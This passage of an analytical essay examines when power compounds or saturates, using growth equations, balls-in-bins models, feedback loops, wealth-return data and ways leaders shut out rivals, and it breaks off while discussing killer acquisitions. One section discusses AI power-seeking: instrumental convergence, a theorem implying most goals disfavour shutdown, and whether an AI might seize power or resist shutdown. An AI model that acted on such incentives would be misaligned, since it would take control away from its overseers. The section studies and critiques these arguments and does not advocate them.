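# The accumulation of power: when it compounds and when it saturates

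## What it means for power to compound or to saturate

The accumulation of power is growth in what a person, firm, state or other organised group can get done. Economists study it as growing wealth and market share, and political scientists study it as the rise of states and ruling groups. AI safety researchers took it up more recently, because a developer or country that leads in artificial intelligence might use its lead to gain a larger one. Power helps its holder get more power, which suggests that whoever is ahead should pull further ahead. All of these fields therefore face the puzzle of why nobody has yet ended up with everything.

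On one view, power compounds because those who hold it can use it to gain more and to remove competitors who might have checked them. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, and *What is the Matthew effect?* finds it in Lenski's 1966 theory of social stratification, where dominant groups use their power to gain more. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, argues that processes in which each step makes the next one easier are likely to be common in political life. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, models rival lineages that invest in power over generations, and concludes that in large societies power and resources end up with a few, a trend that "will not self-correct". Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that AI speeds up winner-take-all dynamics in which advantages "compound rather than diminish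 over time" and competitors drop out.

On the other view, returns fall as power grows, and rivals catch up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even machines that can design better machines need not set off explosive growth, since good ideas may get harder to find and some other input may run short. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) takes the prospect of runaway growth seriously but finds fairly convincing the objection that followers can copy what the leader had to discover. The present distribution of power also gives this view some support. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which argues that the problem is worth worrying about, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1 per cent. Pierson (2015), in *Power and path dependence*,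 writes that scholars of American politics who looked for a decisive advantage for the better-resourced "mostly haven't found it", though he means this as a criticism of his discipline.

Both camps accept that power brings more power, but they disagree about how much more. A phrase like "the rich get richer" is too vague to settle that.

### Power, shares and leads

Power is the capacity to bring about what one wants across many possible goals, including against resistance. Money and soldiers count as power because they serve many goals, while the key to a single door hardly counts. The part about resistance goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that an actor can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Papazyan adopts this definition and, for modelling, narrows it to an asset that raises the holder's chance of winning conflicts over resources. Such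 an asset, which might be lobbying capacity, connections, an organisation or an army, takes resources to build and wears away without upkeep.

*Power and luck* (2012) argues that no definition of this kind can be neutral, because every conception of power carries a moral and political viewpoint. It also argues that narrow definitions made for modelling close off questions by taking the politics out of them. The choice of definition matters in practice too, because anyone who measures power has to pick a stand-in such as revenue, territory or computing capacity, and a finding about one stand-in may not hold for another.

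Accumulation is growth in the amount of power one party holds. Concentration is growth in one party's share of total power. A lead is the ratio of the strongest party's power to that of the next strongest; it diverges when the ratio grows and converges when the ratio shrinks. These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose one party has 40 units of power, a second has 20, and many small parties share another 40. Some years later, the figures are 50, 40 and 10. The strongest party's share has risen from 40 to 50 per cent, while its lead over the second has fallen from 2 to 1.25.

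### Positive feedback is weaker than compounding

Feedback is positive when having more of something raises the amount gained in the next period, and negative when having more lowers that amount. For example, a conquering army faces negative feedback when it must leave a garrison in every town it takes, because it has fewer men to take the next one.

The returns exponent, k, measures the strength of the feedback. It is the percentage by which the amount gained per period rises when the stock held rises by one per cent. Feedback is positive whenever k is above 0, but compounding, which is growth at a constant or rising percentage rate, requires a k of 1 or above.

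If k is 0.5, a party that quadruples its power doubles its yearly gain. The feedback is positive, because more power still brings larger gains. But the gain is only twice as large on four times as much power, so the party's percentage growth rate has halved. Much of the evidence people offer for compounding, that the powerful use their power to get more of it, shows only that k is above 0.

### The growth law

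The simplest law with this property is

dP/dt = aP^k

where P is the stock of power, dP/dt is the speed at which it grows, and a is a constant for how well the party turns power into more power. Dividing both sides by P gives the percentage growth rate, aP^(k−1). If k is below 1, that rate falls as P grows. If k equals 1, the rate stays at a forever. If k is above 1, it rises.

The same equation does service in biology. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, use it for molecules that copy themselves, and epidemiologists use it for the early spread of a disease. *Power law behaviour in the saturation regime of fatality curves*, a study of COVID-19 deaths, gives the solution for any k other than 1:

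P(t) = [P₀^(1−k) + (1−k)at]^(1/(1−k))

where P₀ is the starting stock. For k equal to 1 the solution is the ordinary exponential, P₀e^(at).

If a party starts with P = 1 and a = 0.1, its power initially grows at 10 per cent per period, whatever the exponent.

With k = 0.5, the stock at t = 10 is 2.25 and the growth rate has dropped to 6.7 per cent. The stock never stops growing, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. The first three take 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 periods.

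With k = 1, the stock at t = 10 is 2.72, and every doubling takes 6.9 periods.

With k = 1.5, the stock at t = 10 is 4 and the growth rate has reached 20 per cent. The doublings get quicker, taking 5.9 periods, then 4.1, then 2.9. Because each takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the stock goes to infinity at t = 20. No real quantity does that, so growth with k above 1 must stop following the formula before the predicted stock becomes infinite. The COVID-19 study rules out such exponents for this reason. That seems right for an epidemic but too strict as a general rule, because growth can speed up for a long time before it departs from the formula. Karev and Koonin cite human population growth as a well-established case, with an exponent of 2.

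A k of exactly 1, the boundary between slowing down and speeding up, turns up often because it results whenever the parts of a stock contribute to growth independently of one another. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about living things, whose numbers grow exponentially as long as individuals reproduce independently. Similarly, two workshops that neither help nor hinder each other produce twice what one does. If they get in each other's way, k falls below 1, and if each makes the other more productive, k rises above it. In the molecules that the paper models, single strands pair up with others of their own kind, and a paired strand can't replicate. The more strands there are, the larger the share that is paired, and at high concentrations growth is roughly proportional to the square root of the stock, a k of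 0.5.

Plotting power over time on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis can show which case applies. A straight line means k = 1. A line that bends downwards means k is below 1, as *Is it growing exponentially fast?* explains for epidemics, and by the same logic a line that bends upwards means k is above 1. Squaring the measure of power changes k but keeps it on the same side of 1, so a k of 0.5 becomes 0.75 and a k of 1.5 becomes 1.25. A logarithmic index can move k across 1, however, because exponential growth appears on it as a steady climb with a k of 0.

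### Adding a ceiling

So far nothing stops growth, it only slows. A ceiling enters the law as one more factor:

dP/dt = aP^k(1 − P/K)

where K is the largest stock the surroundings allow. With k = 1 this is the logistic curve, the familiar S-shape. While P is small beside K, the new factor is close to 1 and the ceiling has almost no effect. As P nears K, growth goes to nothing.

The ceiling lowers the effective exponent to k − P/(K − P). If k is 1.5, the party's percentage growth rate rises until its power reaches a third of the ceiling, where the effective exponent falls to 1. After that the percentage rate falls, but the absolute gain per period keeps rising until the party reaches 60 per cent of the ceiling. An observer who looked only at absolute gains would therefore see the party gaining more power each year than the year before, well after it had stopped compounding.

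The ceiling is also very hard to estimate from early growth. In the worked example with k = 1, a ceiling of 100 would give a stock of 2.67 at t = 10, compared with 2.72 with no ceiling. Epidemiologists have had the same difficulty in projecting the final size of an epidemic. *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* fits this generalised logistic curve to case counts and reports that small variations in the exponent change the projected size considerably.

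### Two parties under the same law

Let two parties now grow side by side under the same law, without a ceiling and with a = 0.1 for both, one starting at 2 and the other at 1. The starting lead is 2, and the larger party holds 67 per cent of the total. By t = 10 the picture is this:

| k | Smaller party | Larger party | Lead | Larger party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.66 | 1.63 | 62% |
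| 1 | 2.72 | 5.44 | 2 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 23.3 | 5.8 | 85% |

Size alone widens a lead only when k exceeds 1. When k equals 1, both parties compound, but their shares stay the same however fast they grow. Forethought gives the example of the United States and the United Kingdom: if one economy is eight times the size of the other and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. So power can compound without becoming more concentrated. Concentration also requires k above 1 or some difference between the parties other than size.

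In the row for k = 0.5, the lead shrinks from 2 to 1.63, but the gap between the parties, in units of power, grows from 1 to 1.41. Which of these matters depends on how power affects the chance of winning a conflict. If that chance follows the ratio of the two sides' power, the larger party's chance falls from 67 to 62 per cent. Papazyan instead uses a contest in which only the difference counts, and in the simplest version of that contest the larger party's chance rises from 73 to 80 per cent. The same growth curves therefore imply convergence under the first assumption and growing dominance under the second. Neither assumption is obviously right for every kind of conflict.

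The parties may also differ in a, the skill with which they turn power into more power. Karev and Koonin report a set of labels for the possible outcomes, taken from the study of molecular replicators. When k is below 1, there is "survival of everybody", in which the effect of starting size fades and the ratio of the parties' power settles at a level that depends only on their relative skill. For k = 0.5, a party with twice the a of its rival ends up with four times the power. When k equals 1, there is survival of the fittest, in which the party with the higher a pulls away without limit, however small it was at the start. When k is above 1, there is "survival of the common", in which the larger party wins unless its rival is sufficiently more skilled. At k = 1.5, a party half the size of its rival wins if its a is more than about 41 per cent higher.

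Kovács and colleagues warn that the law is unreliable for parties with almost no power. With k below 1, it gives them an enormous percentage growth rate, so no party can ever die out. Their fuller model, which explicitly tracks the pairing of strands, sets definite limits on how many kinds can coexist. They also find that when a single exponential grower joins a community of sub-exponential ones, it absorbs every increase in the total while the others stay where they were, even if it copies itself more slowly than they do. If the analogy to firms or states holds, a party free of whatever slows the others down would be a greater threat to them than one that is merely larger.

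### When parties compete for the same gains

In the growth law, each party grows independently of the others, and chance plays no part. Mathematicians have also studied a setting in which parties compete for gains that arrive one at a time, and each gain goes to only one party. They model this as balls falling into bins, where the bins can represent competing products and the balls their customers. The probability that a bin gets the next ball is proportional to the number of balls it already holds, raised to the power p. The exponent p plays much the same role as k in the growth law.

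*Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* (Oliveira, 2018) summarizes the known results for a model in which each new ball lands in a bin with probability proportional to the number of balls already there, raised to the power p. If p is above 1, one bin eventually gets every further ball, whatever the starting position. If p is exactly 1, the bins' shares settle at values determined by chance. If p is below 1, the shares even out. When p is between one half and 1, one bin still eventually takes the lead for good, though its margin becomes negligible in percentage terms. When p is one half or less, the lead keeps changing.

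*Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) describes negative feedback as the case in which "the strong gets weaker" and the bins drift towards equality. Negative feedback in this sense concerns shares, so a party can lose share while the amount it holds keeps rising.

Oliveira shows that, in the range of p where the lead keeps changing hands, the first change can take an extremely long time. For p = 0.25 the waiting time grows with the cube of the initial number of balls, so a market that starts ten times as large takes about a thousand times as many new customers before the follower gets ahead. A firm's staying on top for decades is therefore weak evidence that its market tends towards monopoly. For p above 1, *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (2018), also by Oliveira, shows that a bin with more than half of a large number of balls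 will very probably never fall much below its current share, so luck matters mainly early on.

Researchers have applied the model to American wealth data from 1988 to 2012. But *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) cautions that monopoly in real life is usually weaker than in the model, and that often more than one party is very large. Either real exponents seldom stay above 1 for long, or something outside the model weakens monopoly.

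### Four things that people call saturation

Saturation can mean that growth slows in percentage terms or that it stops at a ceiling. In arguments about power, people also use the word for a share that has stopped rising or a lead that is shrinking. Each of these can occur without the others.

A ceiling stops accumulation altogether, but power can keep growing while its growth rate falls. With k = 0.5, the party in the worked example has 2.25 units at t = 10 and about 2,600 at t = 1,000. Diminishing returns to power therefore mean that growth slows in percentage terms, but they give no reason to think it will stop at any particular level.

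A party's power can grow by any amount without its share rising, as the case of k = 1 shows. A share also cannot exceed 100 per cent. If a party with a single rival goes from 90 to 99 per cent of the total, its share rises by only a tenth, but its holding goes from 9 times the rival's to 99 times. On a chart of shares this looks like levelling off, even though the rival has lost nine-tenths of its share.

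When the growth of two parties saturates, the larger one's lead may shrink or persist, depending on whether they have separate ceilings or share one. Suppose each has its own ceiling of 10, with k = 1 and a = 0.1. The larger party slows first as it nears its ceiling, and by t = 50 the ratio of their sizes has fallen from 2 to 1.03. If they instead share one ceiling, as two firms share a market of limited size, their growth slows in the same proportion and the ratio stays at 2. A shared ceiling is worse still for the smaller party if k is above 1, because the ratio rises until growth stops and then stays at that higher level.

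A lead can also close without any slowdown in growth. Forethought notes that China and Japan grew much faster than the United States during parts of the twentieth century by adopting technologies that already existed. The follower's growth then depends on the leader's stock as well as its own, so the simple law, which assumes that each party's growth depends only on its own stock, no longer holds. This is the main reason the largest country might not outgrow the rest even if k were above 1 for each country on its own. Another reason is trade between the smaller countries.

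### Several loops at once

Power usually produces more power through several steps. For example, a firm's revenue pays for research, the research improves its product, and the better product brings in more revenue. Most powerful parties have several of these loops running at once, and k is their combined effect.

A feedback loop exists when a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. Each link in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by one per cent and all else stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the strengths of separate loops to get the value of k at that moment.

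Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one per cent more wealth raises a family's political influence by 0.5 per cent, and that one per cent more influence raises its yearly gain in wealth by 0.6 per cent. This loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Suppose also that one per cent more wealth raises the yearly gain directly, through investment, by 0.8 per cent. Neither loop compounds alone, but together they give a k of 1.1, so the family's fortune grows at a rising percentage rate.

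A loop's strength is the product of its links, so a long loop can be weak even when each link is fairly strong. Four links of 0.8 each give 0.41, and a single link of zero reduces the whole loop to zero. A long list of ways in which power feeds on itself therefore does not show that k is above 1, because some of those loops will contribute very little. Proof that one loop is below 1 does not show that power saturates either, since another loop may make up the difference. The strength of a loop also does not indicate how long a trip around it takes.

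In Cunningham and colleagues' simplest model of AI research, the growing stock is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level. This stock affects its own growth through two loops. In the first, past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder. In the second, better algorithms make more capable AI systems, which help to find better algorithms. If the strengths of the two loops sum to more than 1, progress speeds up even without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They roughly estimate that the sum for AI is currently below 1.

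Simple addition works only when a single stock is accumulating. With two or more, say money and technical knowledge, each stock's growth depends on itself and on the others, and the analyst has to put all of these elasticities in a square table. The condition for acceleration is then that the table's dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the table stretches some particular mix of the stocks, and the dominant one is the largest. Suppose each of two stocks feeds its own growth with an elasticity of 0.5, and the elasticities between them are 0.4 in one direction and 0.9 in the other. Adding up the loops from the first stock gives 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86, which wrongly suggests saturation, because the dominant eigenvalue is 1.1. The sum leaves out the second stock's feedback on itself, which strengthens every trip around the joint loop.

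These numbers are local, meaning that an elasticity measured today holds only for stocks of roughly today's size. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which a k above 1 can turn out to be a temporary "growth spurt". The first is that another necessary step doesn't improve. If a process has two necessary steps with equal costs, and AI makes the second a hundred times cheaper without changing the first, the total cost falls by slightly less than half, and further work on the second step gains almost nothing. The second is that one component has little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at 50 per cent of the hardware's capacity can at most double in speed.

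Economic history provides the longest record of a changing exponent. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, attributes the acceleration of world economic growth over some 10,000 years to a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people began to have fewer children as output rose, so extra output no longer led to extra people. Someone who had measured the loop's strength in 1850 and assumed it was constant would have forecast that growth would keep accelerating.

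## Can power be spent on gaining more power?

The growth law shows what follows from a given returns exponent, but not what sets the exponent for a family, a firm or a government. The usual argument that power compounds is that its holder can spend it on getting more. That argument has five premises:

1. Power serves many ends.
2. Its holder can invest some of it in the means of gaining more.
3. The return on that investment does not fall as power grows.
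4. The holder invests the proceeds rather than consuming or sharing them.
5. The holder keeps the gains.

If all five hold, k is at least 1. If only the first two hold, the feedback is positive, but k could be anywhere above 0.

### Power serves many ends

This premise is almost a tautology, since serving many goals is part of what makes something power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) uses much the same definition, which he takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The substantive claim is that particular things, such as money or computing capacity, fit the definition.

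It may not always be possible to say which of two positions carries more power. Suppose a politician has to choose between running a large city and holding a minor post in the national cabinet. Someone who wants better buses should take the city job, while someone who wants a different foreign policy should take the cabinet post. Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that without substantive information about an agent's final goals, nobody can always rank its options by power. When options can't be ranked, "more power" has no definite meaning, and neither does the rate at which power grows.

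Tarsney still sees at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, and thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. That seems right, since a party that controls the city, the cabinet and everything else can pursue either goal. The claim is less convincing for people and organisations with a moderate amount of power.

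Bales also separates power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to from the resulting wealth, but the patients gain power-to as well. Illegitimate power-over, which Bales calls domination, always leaves someone else with less power. Power-to is the kind that serves many ends, so even if all five premises hold, they establish accumulation but not concentration.

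### Turning one kind of power into another

Power seldom produces more of the same kind directly. It usually has to be converted into another kind first, and most conversions lose some of it. An army cannot make soldiers, for example, so its commander has to take land, tax the people on it and pay recruits out of the taxes.

| Kind of power | What its holder can turn it into | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
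| Money | Soldiers, specialists, information, political influence | Hired loyalty ends with the pay, and sellers charge more when they know the buyer is desperate |
| Coercive force | Land, money, forced labour, obedience to rules | Fighting destroys part of the prize, and the rest needs guarding |
| Information | Better products, profitable trades, knowledge of a rival's weak points | Copies spread, and facts go out of date |
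| Skilled people | Products, weapons, discoveries, a working administration | They want a share of the gains, and they can leave |
| Authority to set rules | Taxes, conscripts, compulsory disclosure, licences to sell or grant | Enforcement costs money, and people evade rules they resent |

Losses multiply along a chain of conversions. If a ruler turns money into soldiers, soldiers into territory and territory into taxes, and loses a fifth of the value at each step, about half is left at the end. To break even, the war must yield nearly twice its cost before those losses.

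However, losing a fixed fraction in each conversion doesn't by itself stop power from compounding. It lowers the constant a in the growth law, which slows growth, but a party ten times as large still gains ten times as much. The exponent falls only if the fraction lost rises with the amount converted. This happens in hiring, where an employer who wants ten thousand good engineers has to accept weaker applicants, or pay more for each, than one who wants ten.

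Money is difficult to turn into authority because most countries forbid the sale of votes, offices and court judgments. Buyers have to rely instead on donations, lobbying and hints of a later job, and they cannot sue an official who takes the favour and then fails to deliver. But a buyer who does obtain authority can make it cheaper to buy more, since whoever sets the rules can also change what money may buy.

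A state can convert force into more power by taking what others have. But Bales points out that even the victor can lose a lot in a war and that an aggressor often can't be sure of winning, so trade may be the better way to get what another nation produces. Trade also benefits the other side, so a strong state that trades instead of conquering may gain more but widen its lead by less.

Information is unusual because its holder still has it after giving it away. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from the fact that competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of producing one more unit, which for information is close to zero. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers also can't judge a piece of information until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. The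 paper concludes that information mainly rewards those who already have capital or market power, since they can use it in their own products or control who else gets it. A large technology company could therefore gain much more power than a freelance reporter from the same information.

They expect AI to make this worse. AI makes it easier for everyone to extract value from public information, which removes frictions that used to protect the people who produced it. At the extreme, they foresee a "capital singularity", in which very few actors, or even one, hold financial, informational and market power. They see no natural limit to this, because they think any two market actors would have more power combined than the total they had separately. If that stayed true at every size, k would be above 1. But they are making a case for collective bargaining over data in a position paper, and they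 argue for this synergy without measuring it. Each merger also leaves fewer partners who hold anything new, so the benefit of combining might well shrink.

The second premise therefore holds, because every kind of power on the list can be converted into other kinds. How well it converts depends on how much of it the holder has and on what else they have.

### Whether returns fall as wealth grows

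Money is the easiest kind of power to measure. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used 12 years of tax records covering Norway's whole population to calculate each person's return on their net worth. Average returns differed greatly between people, with a standard deviation of 22.1 per cent. The choice between safe and risky assets explained only part of this, because returns varied even within narrow asset classes. People who did well in one year tended to do well in others, and richer people earned higher returns.

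If the rate of return rises with wealth, k is above 1. In an invented example, a fortune ten times as large earns 5 per cent a year instead of 4. Its yearly gain is then 12.5 times as large, so k is about 1.1.

But the correlation doesn't show that being rich raises a person's return. Good investors tend to become rich, so the rich would earn more even if the size of a fortune made no difference. An earlier version of the study by Fagereng and colleagues isolates the part of each person's returns that stays with them from year to year. This part accounted for 60 per cent of the explained variation and, below the 95th percentile of wealth, for most of the link between wealth and returns. Among the richest 5 per cent, the link also partly reflected compensation for taking risks.

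For most people, then, the pattern seems to come more from differences in skill (the constant a) than from a k above 1. If so, a windfall would make an ordinary saver richer but wouldn't raise their rate of return much.

I would not count this against the premise, which requires only that returns not fall.

Nothing in the Norwegian findings suggests that they do. Separating the effect of the person from the effect of the fortune may also understate how much size matters, because if someone was rich for all 12 years, the advantages of a large fortune would be counted as a personal trait. In the published version, Fagereng and colleagues attribute the persistence of returns partly to stable differences in risk exposure and in the scale of people's assets, and partly to financial sophistication, information and entrepreneurial talent. Rich people can also gain some of that sophistication by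 hiring experts.

Lasting differences in returns can concentrate wealth even at a k of exactly 1. If one fortune earns 6 per cent a year and another earns 3, and both owners reinvest everything, the ratio between them doubles every 24 years. But the returns of parents and children are only mildly correlated, so heirs will often lose part of that advantage.

These results may not hold for the very largest holders of power. A Norwegian household is tiny compared with the markets it invests in, but a fortune that made up most of a market could not keep earning much more than the market as a whole. Other kinds of power may also behave differently from money. For example, Bales grants that diminishing returns could undermine the feedback loops that might speed up AI.

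### Investing, consuming and sharing

A high return produces no growth if the holder spends it. The growth rate is the return multiplied by the share reinvested:

g = s × r

where r is the return and s the share of it that the holder puts back. A party that earns 8 per cent and reinvests half grows at 4 per cent a year. A party that earns 5 per cent and reinvests everything grows at 5 per cent. If both start with 100, they have about 711 and 1,147 after fifty years. Even if the high earner starts with twice as much, the other overtakes it after about 72 years. To keep pace, the high earner would have to reinvest 62.5 per cent.

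Power can compound even if the holder reinvests only part of the gains. A party that always reinvests half its gains grows more slowly than it could, but its k is the same. The share reinvested lowers k only if it shrinks as the party gets richer. Suppose that, as a fortune grows, its return rises from 4 to 5 per cent while the share reinvested drops from 80 to 60 per cent. The growth rate then falls from 3.2 to 3 per cent, despite the higher return.

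People spend power instead of reinvesting it because they want comfort, provide for relatives, and know they will die. Leaders also have to reward the supporters who keep them in place. Some of this spending is also investment, since a gift to an ally may secure loyalty. Other things equal, parties that reinvest more grow faster, so over time they hold more of the total. The typical person's habits may therefore be a poor guide to those of the largest holders. However, families must also pass on the habit of reinvesting, which is a matter for the studies of political dynasties.

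### Why AI systems might reinvest more than people do

An AI system has no need for comfort and no children to provide for. If it has a goal with no deadline that more resources would always serve better, it has reason to put off spending. A party that starts with one unit and earns 5 per cent a year will have about 130 units after a century if it reinvests everything. If it spends half its income each year, its total spending plus what it has left comes to about 23. A person who won't live to see the larger sum may sensibly prefer the smaller one, but a system that cared only about the total would keep reinvesting.

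The more general idea is instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, would help achieve a wide range of final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this for Markov decision processes. These are simplified worlds with a finite number of states, in which the current state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives each state a number and stands for a goal. A policy tells the agent what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The power of a state s is then the average, over many possible goals, of how well the agent could do from there:

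POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the discounted reward that an optimal policy collects, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose between two states to settle in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers, and one that can choose among three has 3/4.

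According to the theorem, actions that keep more options open are optimal for "most" goals, where "most" is counted over all the ways of reassigning any given reward function's rewards among the states. If the options after one action include a copy of those after another, every reassignment that favours the smaller set can be paired with one, made by swapping states, that favours the larger set. The larger set is therefore favoured at least as often as the smaller one. For example, if a far-sighted agent can either shut down permanently or stay for good in any of ten other states, and all the rewards differ, shutdown is the best outcome under only one reassignment in eleven.

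The result assumes a finite world that the agent can fully observe, an agent that acts optimally, and equal weight for every reassignment. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks are only partially observable, that trained systems rarely act optimally, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Even within the model, seeking power sometimes delays an agent in reaching its goal. In one example, the route that keeps three outcomes open is optimal for only a third of goals, because the other route leads more directly to two of the three.

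The theorem also concerns which choices an agent makes, not how fast its power grows. On this measure, power saturates. With random rewards, n options give a power of n/(n + 1), so an eleventh option adds less than 0.01 and the total never exceeds 1. Keeping options open can also conflict with reinvestment, because money spent on a factory can't be spent on anything else. At most, the theorem supports the premise about what holders of power do with their gains, not the premise about returns.

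In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that agents may not pursue power even when it would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. And an agent that does pursue power might not want enough of it to permanently disempower humanity.

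He also objects to the counting of reassignments. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going in, and designers have an easy way to make the agent safe. If a clever agent would instead treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, which depends on the goals that training produces. That would weaken the argument about shutdown too.

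Turner and colleagues had already conceded that some reassignments may be more likely than others, but they add that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad accepts that training sometimes instils the wrong goals, but doubts that the errors would be large enough to cause a catastrophe. Part of his evidence is that when he asked the language model GPT-4o, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do during a long task.

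Bales's reservation is that whether an AI system has reason to keep seeking power depends on the scope of its goals. A trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, has reason to gather resources without end, but one that aims to give advice on a single trade within the next minute does not. He considers it an open empirical question which sort of goal future systems will have, but guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

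As Thorstad presents the argument about AI risk, Carlsmith claims only that some misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways, not that all capable agents will. The argument also relies on earlier premises about which systems people will be able to build and want to build. Whether a system seeks power also depends on its odds of success. A system that could take over easily and almost without risk would need only a slight preference for doing so. One that might fail has to consider what it would lose by failing, what it could get by cooperating, and whether its goal leaves enough time for the attempt to be worthwhile.

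These doubts weaken predictions of an AI takeover more than they weaken the premise about reinvestment. Reinvesting profits is nothing like robbing a bank, and an AI system might do it because its owners told it to. The owners would then decide whether to consume or share the profits instead, and they are people or organisations with the usual reasons to spend.

### Keeping the gains

Reinvested gains add to power only if the holder can keep them. With losses included, the growth rate is s × r minus the fraction of the stock lost each year. Some loss is ordinary, such as the upkeep that Papazyan's model requires. A party that earns 5 per cent, reinvests all of it and loses 3 per cent of its stock each year grows at 2 per cent, which is slow but still compounds.

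Losses that rise with size are more serious. Suppose the same party loses 1 per cent a year when it has one unit of power, 2 per cent when it has two, and so on. Growth then stops at five units, where the 5 per cent loss cancels the whole return. This is the growth law with a ceiling, and the ceiling comes from losses provoked by the party's size, even though it still has plenty to invest in.

Bales gives reasons to expect an AI system to suffer losses if it tries to gain power by force. People would probably retaliate, perhaps by trying to shut it down, and could use the AI systems still under their control. If several AI systems were competing, people could ally with some against others. If humanity had weapons that could survive a first strike, the risk of retaliation might outweigh the benefit of taking Earth's resources.

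New knowledge can spread to rivals without any conflict. Vincent and colleagues note that AI companies train their systems on other people's work, sometimes pirated, and that rival companies then try to train on the output of the leading systems. Part of what a leader spends on research therefore helps its competitors.

Those who hold power can defend their gains with guards, lawyers and secrecy, but that takes resources they could have invested. Private fortunes get much of this protection cheaply, because courts and police defend property at public expense. However, the state that protects a fortune can also tax or seize it. A party stronger than any state would have to pay for its own defence.

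## Can the strongest party shut out its rivals?

A party whose own growth is slowing can still gain share if it keeps others from growing. The growth law doesn't account for this effect on rivals. Strong parties can neutralise competitors in four ways: defeating them, deterring them, absorbing them, and changing the rules under which everyone competes.

### What each method does to a lead

Suppose three parties hold 40, 35 and 25 units of power. If the strongest destroys the weakest without losing any power, its share rises from 40 to 53 per cent, but it still has only 1.14 times as much power as the second party. If it instead absorbs all of the weakest party's power, it has 65 units to the second party's 35, or 1.86 times as much. Deterrence changes neither the leader's share nor this ratio at first, because the rivals keep the power they have. They stop investing in more, but may start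 again as soon as the leader looks weak. Changing the rules makes it harder for rivals to turn power into more power, which lowers their a in the growth law without changing the leader's.

Deterring rivals costs less than fighting them, provided they believe the threat. A firm can keep spare capacity so that a newcomer expects a price war, or it can make its customers expensive to win over. Narayanan and Kapur suggest in *Up the Stack* that AI developers have little hold over their customers at present, because their models are largely interchangeable and switching is cheap. They expect developers to respond by embedding their products in customers' operations to make leaving costly. A rival's product would then have to be enough of an improvement to outweigh the cost of switching.

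Changing the rules often means influencing a government. During the American railroad boom of the late nineteenth century, businessmen formed trusts, alliances that let them charge monopoly prices. According to Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption*, they often kept these going by bribing politicians to ignore them. Firms can also write their own rules. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the largest technology companies grew thanks to open internet standards and then built a closed structure on top of them. A firm that gained from open rules while it was small can thus gain from closed ones once it is large. However, a later government can repeal advantages that firms bought from an earlier one. Prospect points to the secret ballot and other reforms that widened democratic participation in the United States, though they took decades to arrive.

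### Buying a rival

Buying rivals works because a rival is often worth more to the leader than to its own shareholders. Suppose the leader earns 100 a year while it is alone in a market. If a newcomer enters, the leader will earn 50 and the newcomer 30. The newcomer's owners should accept any offer worth more than 30 a year, and the leader should be willing to pay up to the 50 it would otherwise lose. If finishing the newcomer's product would cost money and mostly take sales from something the leader already makes, the leader's best plan is to buy the project and stop work on it.

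Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma named these purchases in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), a study of the pharmaceutical industry. They found that acquired drug projects were less likely to continue when they overlapped with the buyer's own products, especially if the buyer faced little competition. They estimated that only a small minority of the acquisitions they studied were killer acquisitions.

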